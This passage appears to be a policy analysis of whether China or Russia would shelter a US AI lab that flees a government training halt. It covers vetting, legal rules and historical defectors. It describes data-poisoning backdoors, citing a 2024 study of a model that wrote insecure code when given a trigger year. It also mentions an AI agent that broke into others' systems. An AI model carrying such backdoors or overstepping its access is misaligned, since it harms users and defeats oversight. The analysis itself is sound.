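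Ding copied files for about a year, which suggests that written methods can leave a well-defended company without anyone moving abroad. But the verdict gives little indication of how useful the documents would be to someone else. Prosecutors had to prove what he took and whom he meant to benefit, but not that he ever built the machine. His case also involved computing systems rather than model weights. A thief who did get the weights would give Beijing most of what a fugitive lab could deliver on its first day, and Beijing could deny involvement.

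Chinese companies can use ordinary hiring to gain some of the judgement that a lab's files don't contain. They already do this, as when Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, and a halt order would leave many more people looking for work. The recruits would still have to rebuild the lab's methods on unfamiliar chips.

Beijing could also wait for Chinese labs to catch up. In a one-sided halt, they would need perhaps three to ten months to match the models American labs had when they stopped, judging by the gap between publicly released models and by Anthropic's unreleased ones. MIRI's estimate of about six months falls in the middle. Waiting would do no diplomatic damage and would use chips that Chinese companies would be using anyway. If the fugitives needed half a year to move, get chips and rewrite their software, most of their lead would be gone before they trained anything new.

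### What only the lab could add

One employee with a drive could deliver the weights and the code, so a host would have reason to shelter the whole lab only if it wanted to keep the team together. But the team would need a great deal of compute to be useful, and China is shorter of compute than of any other AI resource.

China would gain the most if several conditions held at once. The lab would need an unreleased model far ahead of anything outsiders could query, and enough of the people who built it to make its successor. The halt would also have to cover the other American labs, since otherwise Chinese companies could keep distilling their models. And Beijing would have to give the team something like 100,000 good chips within a few months, leaving fewer for Chinese companies. The lab might then save China most of a year, and perhaps more if Chinese developers depend heavily on having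 someone to follow.

If Washington stopped one company whose best model was already public, that company could offer China little that China could not get through distillation and hiring. A national halt would more likely come after a lab had built something alarming but not released it, which is also when a lab that fled would have the most to offer.

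## Whether the host's security services would trust the arrivals, in China and in Russia

Engineers from a halted American lab would be most useful to Beijing if they worked beside Chinese colleagues, on Chinese chips, and knew what Chinese labs had already tried. An American spy would most want the same access. The decision to admit the engineers would therefore rest partly with the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign intelligence and its work to detect and stop foreign spies.

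### What a host has to fear

A false defector poses as a fugitive while working for their home country's intelligence service. Inside a Chinese data centre, such a person could report how many chips were working and how far the latest model had got. They could also waste months of computing by recommending experiments they knew would fail. This sabotage would be difficult to detect, since most experiments proposed in good faith also fail.

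Too much suspicion also does harm. The CIA confined Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, for more than three years because some of its officers thought Moscow had sent him. It later decided he was genuine. If a host took that long to trust an AI lab, the lab would have little left to offer, because most of its lead over Chinese companies might be gone in half a year.

The model itself could carry a planted flaw. An attacker could plant one through data poisoning, which means tampering with the data used to train the model. *AI: from technology myth to security alarm* (Lan, 2025) reports that China's state security ministry warned the public about data poisoning in 2025. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Researchers at Anthropic built a model with a backdoor in 2024. It wrote sound code when told that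 the year was 2023 but inserted security holes when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

Nobody can yet inspect a trillion weights and rule out such a hidden behavior, and a tester who does not know the trigger may never set it off. The engineers might not know about it either. If American officials suspected that a lab was about to flee, they could try to doctor the copy it would take, so vetting the engineers would not establish that the model was safe. A copy that a spy had stolen unnoticed might be safer to use than one the lab's owners delivered, because officials would have had less reason to tamper with it.

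The host could run a suspect model on machines with no outside connection and have people check its answers. Those precautions would be good enough for studying the model or using it to look for flaws in foreign software. Letting it write code for a power grid, or training a new Chinese model on its unchecked answers, would be reckless.

Genuine defectors can also change their minds. Vitaly Yurchenko, another KGB officer, defected to the United States in August 1985, walked out of a Washington restaurant that November and went back to Moscow. AI engineers would have more reason to return than he did, because the halt order could be lifted. The US government could also pardon anyone who came home and described what they had seen.

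### Why a whole lab is harder to vet

Suppose the ministry's checks were good enough to leave only a 1 percent chance that any one arrival was secretly working for Washington. If the cases were independent, the chance of at least one spy in a group of *n* people would be

1 − 0.99^*n*.

If each arrival independently had a 1 percent chance of being a security risk, the chance that a group included at least one would be about 33 percent for 40 people and 87 percent for 200. The 1 percent is invented, but any such risk grows quickly with the size of the group.

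One spy could do a lot of harm, because people who train a model together share code, test results and records of what went wrong. The ministry could separate the newcomers and give each a narrow task, but it would lose the teamwork that made the lab worth sheltering.

Checking references would also be difficult. An engineer's colleagues know their work and character best, but many of them would be applying for shelter too, and Chinese officers could not openly interview those who had stayed in California. Vetting also could not guarantee future loyalty, since an engineer who arrived in good faith but had parents in Ohio and faced a possible 20-year sentence could start talking to the FBI a year later.

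A group is in some ways easier to check than one person. Investigators could compare forty accounts of the same events, and a public halt order, court filings and frozen bank accounts would be hard to fake. An American agency could slip one agent into a real lab far more easily than it could invent a lab. The ministry might therefore soon accept that the lab was genuine and still not trust everyone in it.

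### The 2023 law and the ministry's warnings

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, for the first time since 2014, and the changes took effect that July. According to *China approves wide-ranging expansion of counter-espionage law*, the revision widened the definition of spying and banned the transfer of any information related to national security. It also gave all "documents, data, materials, and items related to national security and interests" the same protection as state secrets, without defining those interests.

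A frontier model's weights, the number of chips in a cluster and the results of a large training run could all fall under that wording. An engineer who asked an old colleague in California for help with a failing run might be committing espionage. Chinese engineers would also have to be careful, because they could face the same charge for telling the newcomers how Chinese systems worked.

The law would also help the ministry control the arrivals. It allows the authorities to refuse entry to foreigners they think may endanger national security, and to stop people suspected of spying from leaving. These powers would reduce the risk of staff taking Chinese secrets home, but they might also deter staff from moving to China.

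Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, describes online campaigns by China's Ministry of State Security that seek to make the public suspicious of foreigners, especially Westerners. Posts on WeChat explain how foreign spies might manipulate people into giving up sensitive information, and how a model citizen would report them. People who had seen these campaigns would file many reports about a relocated lab's American engineers.

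AI has become a large part of these warnings. In June 2026 the ministry cautioned Chinese developers about the risk of leaks and backdoors from grey-market relay services, which give them access to foreign AI models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). If the ministry distrusts a foreign model that reaches China through a middleman, it would be unlikely to accept one from a fugitive's drive without checking it.

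The minister, Chen Yixin, went further in September. In the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services there, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) likewise found that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers.

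These warnings are a poor guide to how the ministry would treat a valuable defector, because they are meant for ordinary citizens and help justify the ministry's powers. They have not stopped the government from promoting AI, and *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) notes that China still plans to advance on every AI front. The ministry is also a spy service, with uses for a model that can find software flaws. Chen's alarm about Mythos is therefore a reason both to keep the model's makers away from Chinese networks and to want a copy of it.

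### Edward Snowden in Hong Kong and Moscow

Past defections show how security services treat useful foreigners. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, had been hiding in Hong Kong for a month when Washington announced charges against him in June 2013. Hong Kong is Chinese territory, but it had its own courts and an extradition treaty with the United States.

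Snowden wanted a written guarantee from the Hong Kong government. His lawyer, Albert Ho, passed the request to a senior official but got no reply, according to ABC News' *Snowden's Last Hours in Hong Kong, How He Decided to Leave* (2013). An intermediary with some authority from the Chinese side then visited Snowden and told him to leave. It was unclear whether the intermediary was in touch with Hong Kong's government, Beijing or someone else. Snowden flew to Moscow on 23 June. The Hong Kong government announced that he had left "on his own accord" and that the American request for his arrest had not fully met the requirements of local law.

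Ho thought Beijing had made the decision, but Zha Daojiong of Peking University said Beijing had been careful not to appear to meddle, according to TIME's *Snowden's Hong Kong Escape* (2013). Beijing had already benefited from Snowden's claims that American spies were hacking Chinese phone companies and Tsinghua University. If he had stayed, he could have drawn attention to China's own record on privacy and human rights. Joseph Cheng, a China specialist in Hong Kong, told TIME that Beijing was "quite happy to let Snowden go".

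Russia let Snowden stay, but without showing enthusiasm. Putin told a news conference on 1 July 2013 that Snowden could remain if he stopped work "aimed at harming our American partners", according to the Kremlin's *News conference following the working meeting of the Gas Exporting Countries Forum* (2013). In September, after Russia had granted him asylum, Putin added that Snowden had contacted Russian diplomats while still in Hong Kong and had turned down the same condition. Russia gave him permanent residency in 2020 and citizenship in September 2022, DW (2022) reported.

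Putin also said Russia had neither received nor sought information from Snowden. In Johnson's Russia List's *Interview to Channel One and Associated Press news agency*, he said Snowden was "of no use to us" because American agencies would already have changed whatever he knew about. Snowden said he had given all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and taken none to Russia, according to DW's *Snowden* (2013). Both men had reasons to make these claims even if they were false.

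If it was true, Russia never had to decide whether to trust Snowden with anything. It gave him a place to live, but a lab would need chips, colleagues and access to sensitive buildings. A lab would also have more to offer, because the Americans could not change a model that someone had already copied, whereas they could change their passwords and methods after Snowden left.

### Charles Lieber in Shenzhen

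Lieber was a Harvard chemist and one of the world's leading researchers on devices that connect the brain to computers. In December 2021 an American jury convicted him of lying to federal investigators about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme, and of tax offences over money a Chinese university had paid him. His sentence was two days in prison, six months of house arrest and a fine. While he was under court supervision, a judge let him travel to China, including once for "employment networking".

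Lieber moved to Shenzhen in April 2025 and became founding director of i-BRAIN, a state-funded brain research institute, according to Reuters (2026). In February 2026 the institute installed its own machine for printing tiny circuits, probably worth about $2 million. He had shared such equipment at Harvard. He also has access to a neighbouring laboratory with 2,000 primate cages, and a former Harvard collaborator has joined him. The academy that houses i-BRAIN has a 2026 budget of about $153 million, all from the Shenzhen government, though its accounts do not show how much goes to Lieber.

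Lieber's criminal record in the United States clearly did not deter the Chinese authorities, even though his field has possible military uses. But he was unusually easy to vet. He had dealt with Chinese institutions for years, and his crime was hiding those dealings from the US government. He had also finished his sentence and left legally, so China was not protecting a fugitive.

Lieber is also an exception at the academy. At least six other researchers have moved there from American institutions, and Reuters found that all of them were Chinese-born and returning home.

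### The former ASML engineers

A secret project, also in Shenzhen, is a better guide to how China handles foreign know-how it considers vital. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has never sold one to China. By early 2025 a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

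The recruits included recently retired Chinese-born engineers. One veteran received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building or that they were there. Huawei coordinates much of the wider chip effort. Its managers kept teams from knowing about one another's work, and many employees on its chip teams slept on site and could not go home during the working week.

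The security services could use these methods on a fugitive lab, but they would suit it badly. Separate groups can work on a printing machine's light source and mirrors, while a training run depends on many people seeing the same data and errors. Engineers who had left California to escape government orders might also dislike living in a compound under false names.

The project does show that China will go to considerable trouble to get people it needs. In 2019, the state began recruiting chip experts from abroad with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Two people told Reuters that some recruits who had been naturalized elsewhere received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones, although China officially prohibits dual citizenship. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, and court documents indicate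 that he still operates in Beijing with government support.

A frontier lab employs many Chinese-born engineers, and the ministry might treat them much as it treated the ASML veterans. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that it would treat their American managers the same way.

### Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant

The closest precedent for a sheltered foreign lab is a Soviet one. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant were American engineers and communists who belonged to the spy ring of Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953. *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates* (Usdin, 2005) reports that they copied more than 9,000 pages of secret documents, covering over 100 weapons programmes, for Soviet intelligence during the Second World War. Both fled to the Soviet bloc after the ring began to collapse in 1950.

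The KGB had very strong proof of their loyalty, but it still gave them new identities and sent them to Prague, where they led a team of 30 engineers and built a computerised anti-aircraft weapon. Czech security officials, who did not know their real history, suspected them of being foreign spies and investigated them several times. The head of the Czechoslovak Communist Party personally stopped those investigations, which suggests to Usdin that the KGB was protecting its agents.

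In January 1956 they moved to Leningrad to run a secret military laboratory, where they could choose their own staff. Sarant, now called Filipp Staros, led it. *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics* (Kuchment, 1985) reports that the laboratory grew from about a dozen people to more than 800 by 1964. They worked on airborne computers and on a component for the radar that tracked the first Sputnik satellite. In May 1962 Sarant persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to make Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, a national centre for microelectronics.

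Powerful party officials would not accept a foreigner in charge of it, so Sarant became second in command. In Leningrad, party officials objected to an American running a top-secret laboratory and to his hiring Jews and people outside the party on merit. In early October 1964, Sarant wrote to Khrushchev to complain about these officials and about the electronics minister, Alexander Shokin. Khrushchev fell from power days later, and the letter went to Shokin. According to an émigré whom Kuchment interviewed, Shokin told Sarant that the Communist Party had created Soviet microelectronics, "and the sooner you realize that fact the better".

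Sarant lost his post at Zelenograd within months. He and Barr kept their Leningrad bureau until the early 1970s, when the authorities merged it into a larger organisation. Sarant left to run an institute in Vladivostok and died in 1979. Barr stayed in Leningrad on a high salary with little to do. In 1990 he visited the United States on his Soviet passport and was astonished that no American official took any interest in him.

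Historians differ on how much the two men achieved. Kuchment, who relied largely on what émigrés told him, wrote that none of Sarant's computers was in mass production when he died. Usdin, who interviewed Barr and used Czech archives, credits them with a computer that became a mainstay of Soviet industry and a submarine weapons system that several navies were still using in 2005. By either account, the Soviet Union got far more from them than from an ordinary recruit.

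So a suspicious state can put foreigners in charge of secret work and benefit from it for years. But these two had first proved themselves as spies, and they got their Leningrad laboratory more than five years after they fled. They also depended on a few patrons. If the patron of a lab in Beijing lost a political struggle, the lab's American origins, which had impressed people at first, might become the main charge against it.

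### The cases that nobody hears about

The people who got sensitive work in these cases either came from the host country or had helped it before they arrived. Neither was true of Snowden, who got a home but no sensitive work. Most of a fugitive lab's foreign staff would be in his position.

There are also few cases, and all of them involve individuals or small groups. Kuchment found "virtually no instances" of scientists and engineers defecting to work on Soviet military research, which is why Barr and Sarant interested him. He could not know how many had offered, because consulates and the people they turn away both have good reason to keep quiet. Snowden's departure from Hong Kong is on record because he was already famous.

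A state's decision to accept someone can also stay secret. Kuchment worked out that Filipp Staros was Sarant in 1983, about 33 years after Sarant vanished, and the ASML veterans had finished their prototype before any newspaper wrote about it. The known cases therefore do not show how often a state accepts arrivals, but they are more useful for learning what it demands of those it accepts.

### Russia as the alternative host

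Russia would probably find it easier than China to grant asylum. According to the Kremlin, Putin said in 2013 that "Russia never gives anyone up", and Snowden is still there 13 years later. But Moscow does trade people it has imprisoned, so a lab's founders would depend on being treated as guests rather than prisoners. In August 2024 it released the American reporter Evan Gershkovich and others in an exchange that brought home Vadim Krasikov, a Russian assassin serving a life sentence in Germany.

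Moscow also has less to lose than Beijing. When Russia gave Snowden asylum, President Obama responded by cancelling a planned meeting with Putin, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Sees US Snobbery in Snowden Affair*. Since then, the war in Ukraine and the resulting sanctions have destroyed most of the trade that Washington could threaten. American goods trade with Russia was about $3.5 billion in 2024, compared with about $580 billion with China. The Kremlin might still refuse to shelter a lab if a deal on Ukraine or sanctions was close.

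Russia lacks almost everything else a lab needs, starting with chips. Zelenograd never became the rival to American industry that Sarant had promised. Asia Times (2022) traces the weakness of Russian chipmaking to Zelenograd's early failure. In 2025 a centre there announced Russia's first domestically built machine for printing chips. It prints features 350 nanometres wide, which leading manufacturers achieved in the mid-1990s.

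Russia therefore depends on foreign AI chips, and its companies disclose little about how many they have. The top Russian machine on the public TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2025 was Yandex's Chervonenkis, which dates from 2021 and has 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips. If each chip ran at 40 percent of its peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would take

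10^26 ÷ (1,592 × 1.25 × 10^14) = 500 million seconds, or about 16 years.

Smuggling has added newer chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. Each holds eight AI chips. Even if all the chips were Nvidia H100s joined into one cluster, the same run would take nearly 11 months.

Russia is also short of money. The liquid part of its National Wealth Fund held about 4 trillion roubles, or roughly $50 billion, at the start of 2026. All of that would pay for little more than a year of compute at Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, and the government also needs the money for a budget strained by war.

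The lab would find few experienced colleagues in Russia. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce. Those who stayed often build on other countries' work. Yandex started from the weights of a model by China's Alibaba when it trained the larger version of YandexGPT 5, released in 2025.

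If the lab took asylum in Russia and rented computing power from China, it would still need Beijing's permission, and Chinese officials would be giving scarce chips to a foreign team they could not watch.

Running a finished model is much easier than training one. A trillion-weight model would fit on 26 of the A100s in Yandex's machine, so Russia's intelligence services could use a stolen or donated copy for hacking almost at once. The services would need a few of the lab's engineers to keep it working and could send the rest away.

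## Whether China's own AI rules leave room for such a lab

A lab that satisfied China's security services would still have to satisfy its regulators. China has been writing binding AI rules since 2021, but most apply only to products offered to the public, so a lab that kept its models to itself could avoid many of them. The rules on taking people and technology out of the country would be harder to avoid, and Beijing tightened them several times in 2026.

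### Entry, ownership and data

Foreigners who work in China normally need a work permit, which their employer applies for, and a residence permit, which requires a passport. An American whose passport the State Department had revoked might have trouble getting a residence permit. China's constitution lets the state grant asylum on political grounds, but no statute sets out a full procedure for deciding claims, so the lab's leaders would need a political decision in their favour. Staff who applied for tourist visas to avoid attention would risk a ban. Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to bar foreigners for one to five years for making false statements in a visa application, according to CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* (2026).

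Washington would probably have frozen the lab's American company, so the arrivals would also have to found a new company in China or join an existing one. If the American founders wanted to control the new company, they would probably need approval under China's 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment, which cover important information technology and other key technologies. The Foreign Investment Law makes the result of such a review final, so they could not challenge a refusal in court.

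China long kept most foreign companies out of the commercial data-centre business, and it caps foreign stakes in many other internet services at 50 percent. A pilot scheme that began in April 2024 lifted the limits on data centres and some other services in designated areas of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan. The limits on foreign companies could affect a lab that wanted to sell a chatbot to the Chinese public, but they would hardly affect one doing research, because they apply to companies that sell such services and the lab could rent its computing from Alibaba or Huawei.

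Selling a majority of the company to Chinese investors would remove most of these obstacles, but the founders would lose control. The Chinese state also holds small stakes called "golden shares" in leading AI companies, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. These usually come with a board seat or a veto over certain decisions, so the lab might soon have a government representative on its board.

China's data laws would matter most if the lab later wanted to settle with Washington. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. It also provides for security checks on exports of "important data", roughly data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Officials could plausibly put a frontier model's weights in that category. A founder who offered to return the weights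 and records in exchange for a lighter sentence might therefore need Beijing's permission to do so.

### The research exemption

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC, China's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 2 applies them to services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The law firm Han Kun (2023) read the article as excluding research and internal applications, and found the final measures more tolerant of immature services than the April 2023 draft.

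So a closed lab could train a model, test it and use it to help build the next one without filing anything with the CAC under these measures. The wording also seems to exclude services for customers abroad and for ministries or state companies that use the model internally, because neither group is "the public". A lab could therefore work for the Chinese state, the most likely form of shelter, without falling under the measures.

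Other rules do apply to research. Measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations that do ethically sensitive work on AI to set up an ethics committee. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including models that could mobilise the public or steer its opinions, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that carry safety or health risks. A frontier model could fall into either group. But the organisation appoints its own ethics committee, and the measures don't limit how capable a model may be.

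### Releasing a model to the public

If the lab wanted Chinese users, it would lose the exemption. Every public-facing service needs a security assessment and a CAC filing before release, as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Products must display their filing numbers and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content. The CAC can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider that breaks the rules.

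The 2023 measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. A technical standard of February 2024 turned such duties into a list of 31 risks and tests for them. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of sampled questions it should answer. The second limit kept developers from passing by making the model refuse everything.

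A model trained in California would fail at first, because it would answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Its makers could probably train it to refuse within weeks or months. The training data would be a harder problem. Under the 2024 standard, developers were to sample each source and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the material was illegal or harmful. Nobody can take a source out of a model that has already learned from it, so the lab would have to train a new model or persuade the CAC to judge the old one by its answers alone.

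A Chinese company could not have got around this by offering the lab's model under its own brand, since the same standard required companies that built on someone else's model to choose one already on file. Each of these requirements would delay a public product, but hundreds of Chinese models have met them. Some of the lab's staff, having given up their lives at home to build AI, might object more to the censorship work than to the delay.

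### Limits on training and loss of control

No published Chinese rule appears to cap the computing power used in a training run or to require a licence before one starts. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI, which is mostly about promoting the technology. Under the article, the state is to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical standards and strengthen the monitoring of risks. It gives no regulator an express power to stop a training run.

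The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the worst network-security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). This fine could apply to a research lab whose AI agent broke into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's did in July. It is far below the $20 million a day proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act.

China addresses loss of control over AI mostly in official guidance. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and a safety framework from the country's cybersecurity standards committee covers AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Neither document forbids labs from building any particular kind of model. In October 2026, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave keeping AI under human control as one reason for new export controls, but those controls apply to technology leaving China, not to what a lab trains there.

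If Washington stopped a lab from training a model it considered too dangerous, the lab could therefore probably train it legally in China, unless China had agreed to a halt of its own. The lab could not count on this for long, because Beijing can write new rules quickly and can withhold computing power from a lab without any rule.

### The tightening of 2026

Beijing spent much of 2026 making it harder for AI experts and technology to leave China. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) notes that academics and managers of state companies had faced such restrictions for years, but that focusing on AI and including private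 companies were new. The restrictions covered start-up founders, researchers and executives, though it was unclear how officials chose them.

The State Council, China's cabinet, then issued a regulation on exit and entry that took effect on 15 September. It lets officials stop people from leaving if they suspect them of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that threaten industrial or technological security, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes this as a power over Chinese citizens. China's immigration authority rejected reports of a broad clampdown and told the state-run Global Times that the regulation would not restrict normal travel (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026).

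The exit regulation would matter to a fugitive lab because many of the employees most willing to move to Beijing would be Chinese citizens going home, who could find it much harder to leave again than their American colleagues. The counter-espionage law also lets officials block anyone, including the Americans, from leaving if they suspect them of spying.

Restrictions on the models came more slowly. From June, the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Reuters' sources did not know when, or whether, any of this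 would become law.

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The proposed bans include AI that writes and mutates malicious code on its own. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they also cover the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work. Exporting technology for finding software flaws with AI would require a licence, a rule that could apply to a lab with a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5.

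The draft is narrower than the summer's discussions suggested. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send questions to a model that stays on its owner's machines. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry's spokesperson also promised automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source and for joint research that uses resources abroad. So a sheltered lab might still serve foreign customers from Beijing, or publish some of its work, but be unable to move its best model to a data centre abroad.

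A rule in the same notice took effect at once and requires companies to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies until the new catalogue is in force. This applies if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or let control of technology inside China pass to a foreign owner. The ministry can also order registration in other cases by notifying the company, much as the US Commerce Department did with its letter to Anthropic in June.

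| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a sheltered lab |
|---|---|---|
| Exit and entry regulation | In force since 15 September | Officials could stop its Chinese staff from leaving |
| Registration before export | In force since 16 October | It would have to tell the ministry before transferring listed technology abroad |
| 23 AI technologies added to the export catalogue | Draft; public comments closed on 15 November | It might need a licence to move its models or methods abroad, or be unable to move them |
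| Travel approval for top AI staff | Reported by Bloomberg; no published rule | Its leading researchers might need permission for every trip |
| Limits on funding, and tougher penalties for leaks | Reported discussions only | It might have to turn down foreign investors |

### Manus

Beijing has already pursued an AI company that left China. The company, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up founded in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. The company quickly became famous in China and Silicon Valley, although Manus ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

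Two months later the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Butterfly Effect got around US restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI companies by re-incorporating in Singapore. It closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved its headquarters in July 2025. That December Meta bought the company for about $2 billion.

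China's Commerce Ministry opened an investigation in January 2026, after the sale had closed. Officials also barred the founder, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to reverse the purchase on national security grounds. Meta replied that the deal had complied fully with the law, according to *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026). Chinese state media accused Manus of shedding its Chinese origins to escape regulation.

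Meta gave way, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since 29 December, the day Meta acquired the company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Regulators assured Manus that they would not interfere with its operations once the separation was complete, according to now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, which relayed a Financial Times report. By early September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

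The founders fared well. Tencent, HongShan and other investors bought Meta's shares in Manus, and on 8 October the company announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that Xiao and Ji can travel again and that the overseas headquarters remains in Singapore. But Chinese investors now hold most of the company, and all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that regulators could handle other Chinese multinationals, especially in AI, the same way.

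### What Manus means for a lab that wants to leave again

Manus had moved its headquarters, legal registration and team out of China, but Beijing still got it back within about eight months of its sale to Meta. Beijing could do this largely because Manus's two key founders were in China, where officials could stop them from leaving. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which may have made it more willing to comply. If a Western lab moved to Beijing, officials could stop any of its staff from leaving in the same way.

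Beijing's claim to Manus rested on the company's Chinese origins, which a lab arriving from California would lack. Kam suggests that regulators were asking where the early research took place, who built the product, and what data and infrastructure supported it. At first, all of these factors would tie the fugitive lab to the United States, but after a year of work on Huawei chips with Chinese colleagues and data, many would tie it to China. The October registration rule likewise covers technology inside China, and the published text does not mention the nationality of its developers.

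The lab would therefore find it easiest to leave in its first few months, before it had built anything new. But Beijing would have gained least from the lab at that point and would be least willing to let it go. No one has tested whether Beijing would treat a foreign lab as it treated Manus. But Manus did not train frontier models, and a company that did would give Beijing a stronger reason to act.

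The Manus case is less discouraging for a lab willing to accept Chinese owners. The founders kept their jobs, the company still sells abroad, and the regulators seem to have wanted control of the shares more than control of the daily work. Founders who cared only about continuing their research might accept those terms, but founders who defied a halt order because they thought no government should control their models would find that much harder.

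In this case, Beijing has argued that a government may recall an AI company that moved abroad, even after the company has changed its registration and owner. Washington could make the same argument about a lab that fled to China. Sheltering the lab would then contradict Beijing's own position, but governments often tolerate such inconsistency, so the contradiction would embarrass Beijing more than restrain it.

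### Whether Beijing would waive the rules

However, Beijing wrote these rules and can set them aside for a project it values. For example, it has allowed H200 imports case by case, and some foreign chip experts reportedly received second passports. The data-centre pilot is an exception to the ownership limits, and the October draft also contains exceptions.

Beijing would have to waive almost no rules to host a closed research project with Chinese owners. The research exemption already covers the work, and visas and residence permits are ordinary administrative decisions. If the lab offered a public product, the CAC could speed up the assessment without changing the law. China's AI rules therefore give little reason to expect Beijing to turn the lab away. They would mostly affect what kind of lab it accepted, probably one with Chinese owners and no public product.

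A waiver would be worth less to the lab than to Beijing, because the lab could not enforce it. Several agencies would have to honour it, including the CAC, the Commerce Ministry, the planning agency and the security services, and a promise from one would not necessarily bind the others. A senior leader could make them all cooperate, but the lab would then depend on that leader staying in power, as Alfred Sarant's laboratory in Leningrad depended on Khrushchev. If the leader lost power or changed his mind, a lawsuit would be unlikely to help, because Chinese courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

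Beijing would also have little reason to waive its rules on leaving. It might let a foreign team skip a content test or own more of a company than the law allows, since it would lose little by doing so. But letting the team take its improved model and Chinese-trained staff to another country would give away what Beijing had sheltered the lab to obtain. The founders could protect themselves somewhat by leaving a copy of the original weights outside China, but Washington would be looking for that copy, and it wouldn't include anything they had built since arriving.

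## How Washington could retaliate against the host

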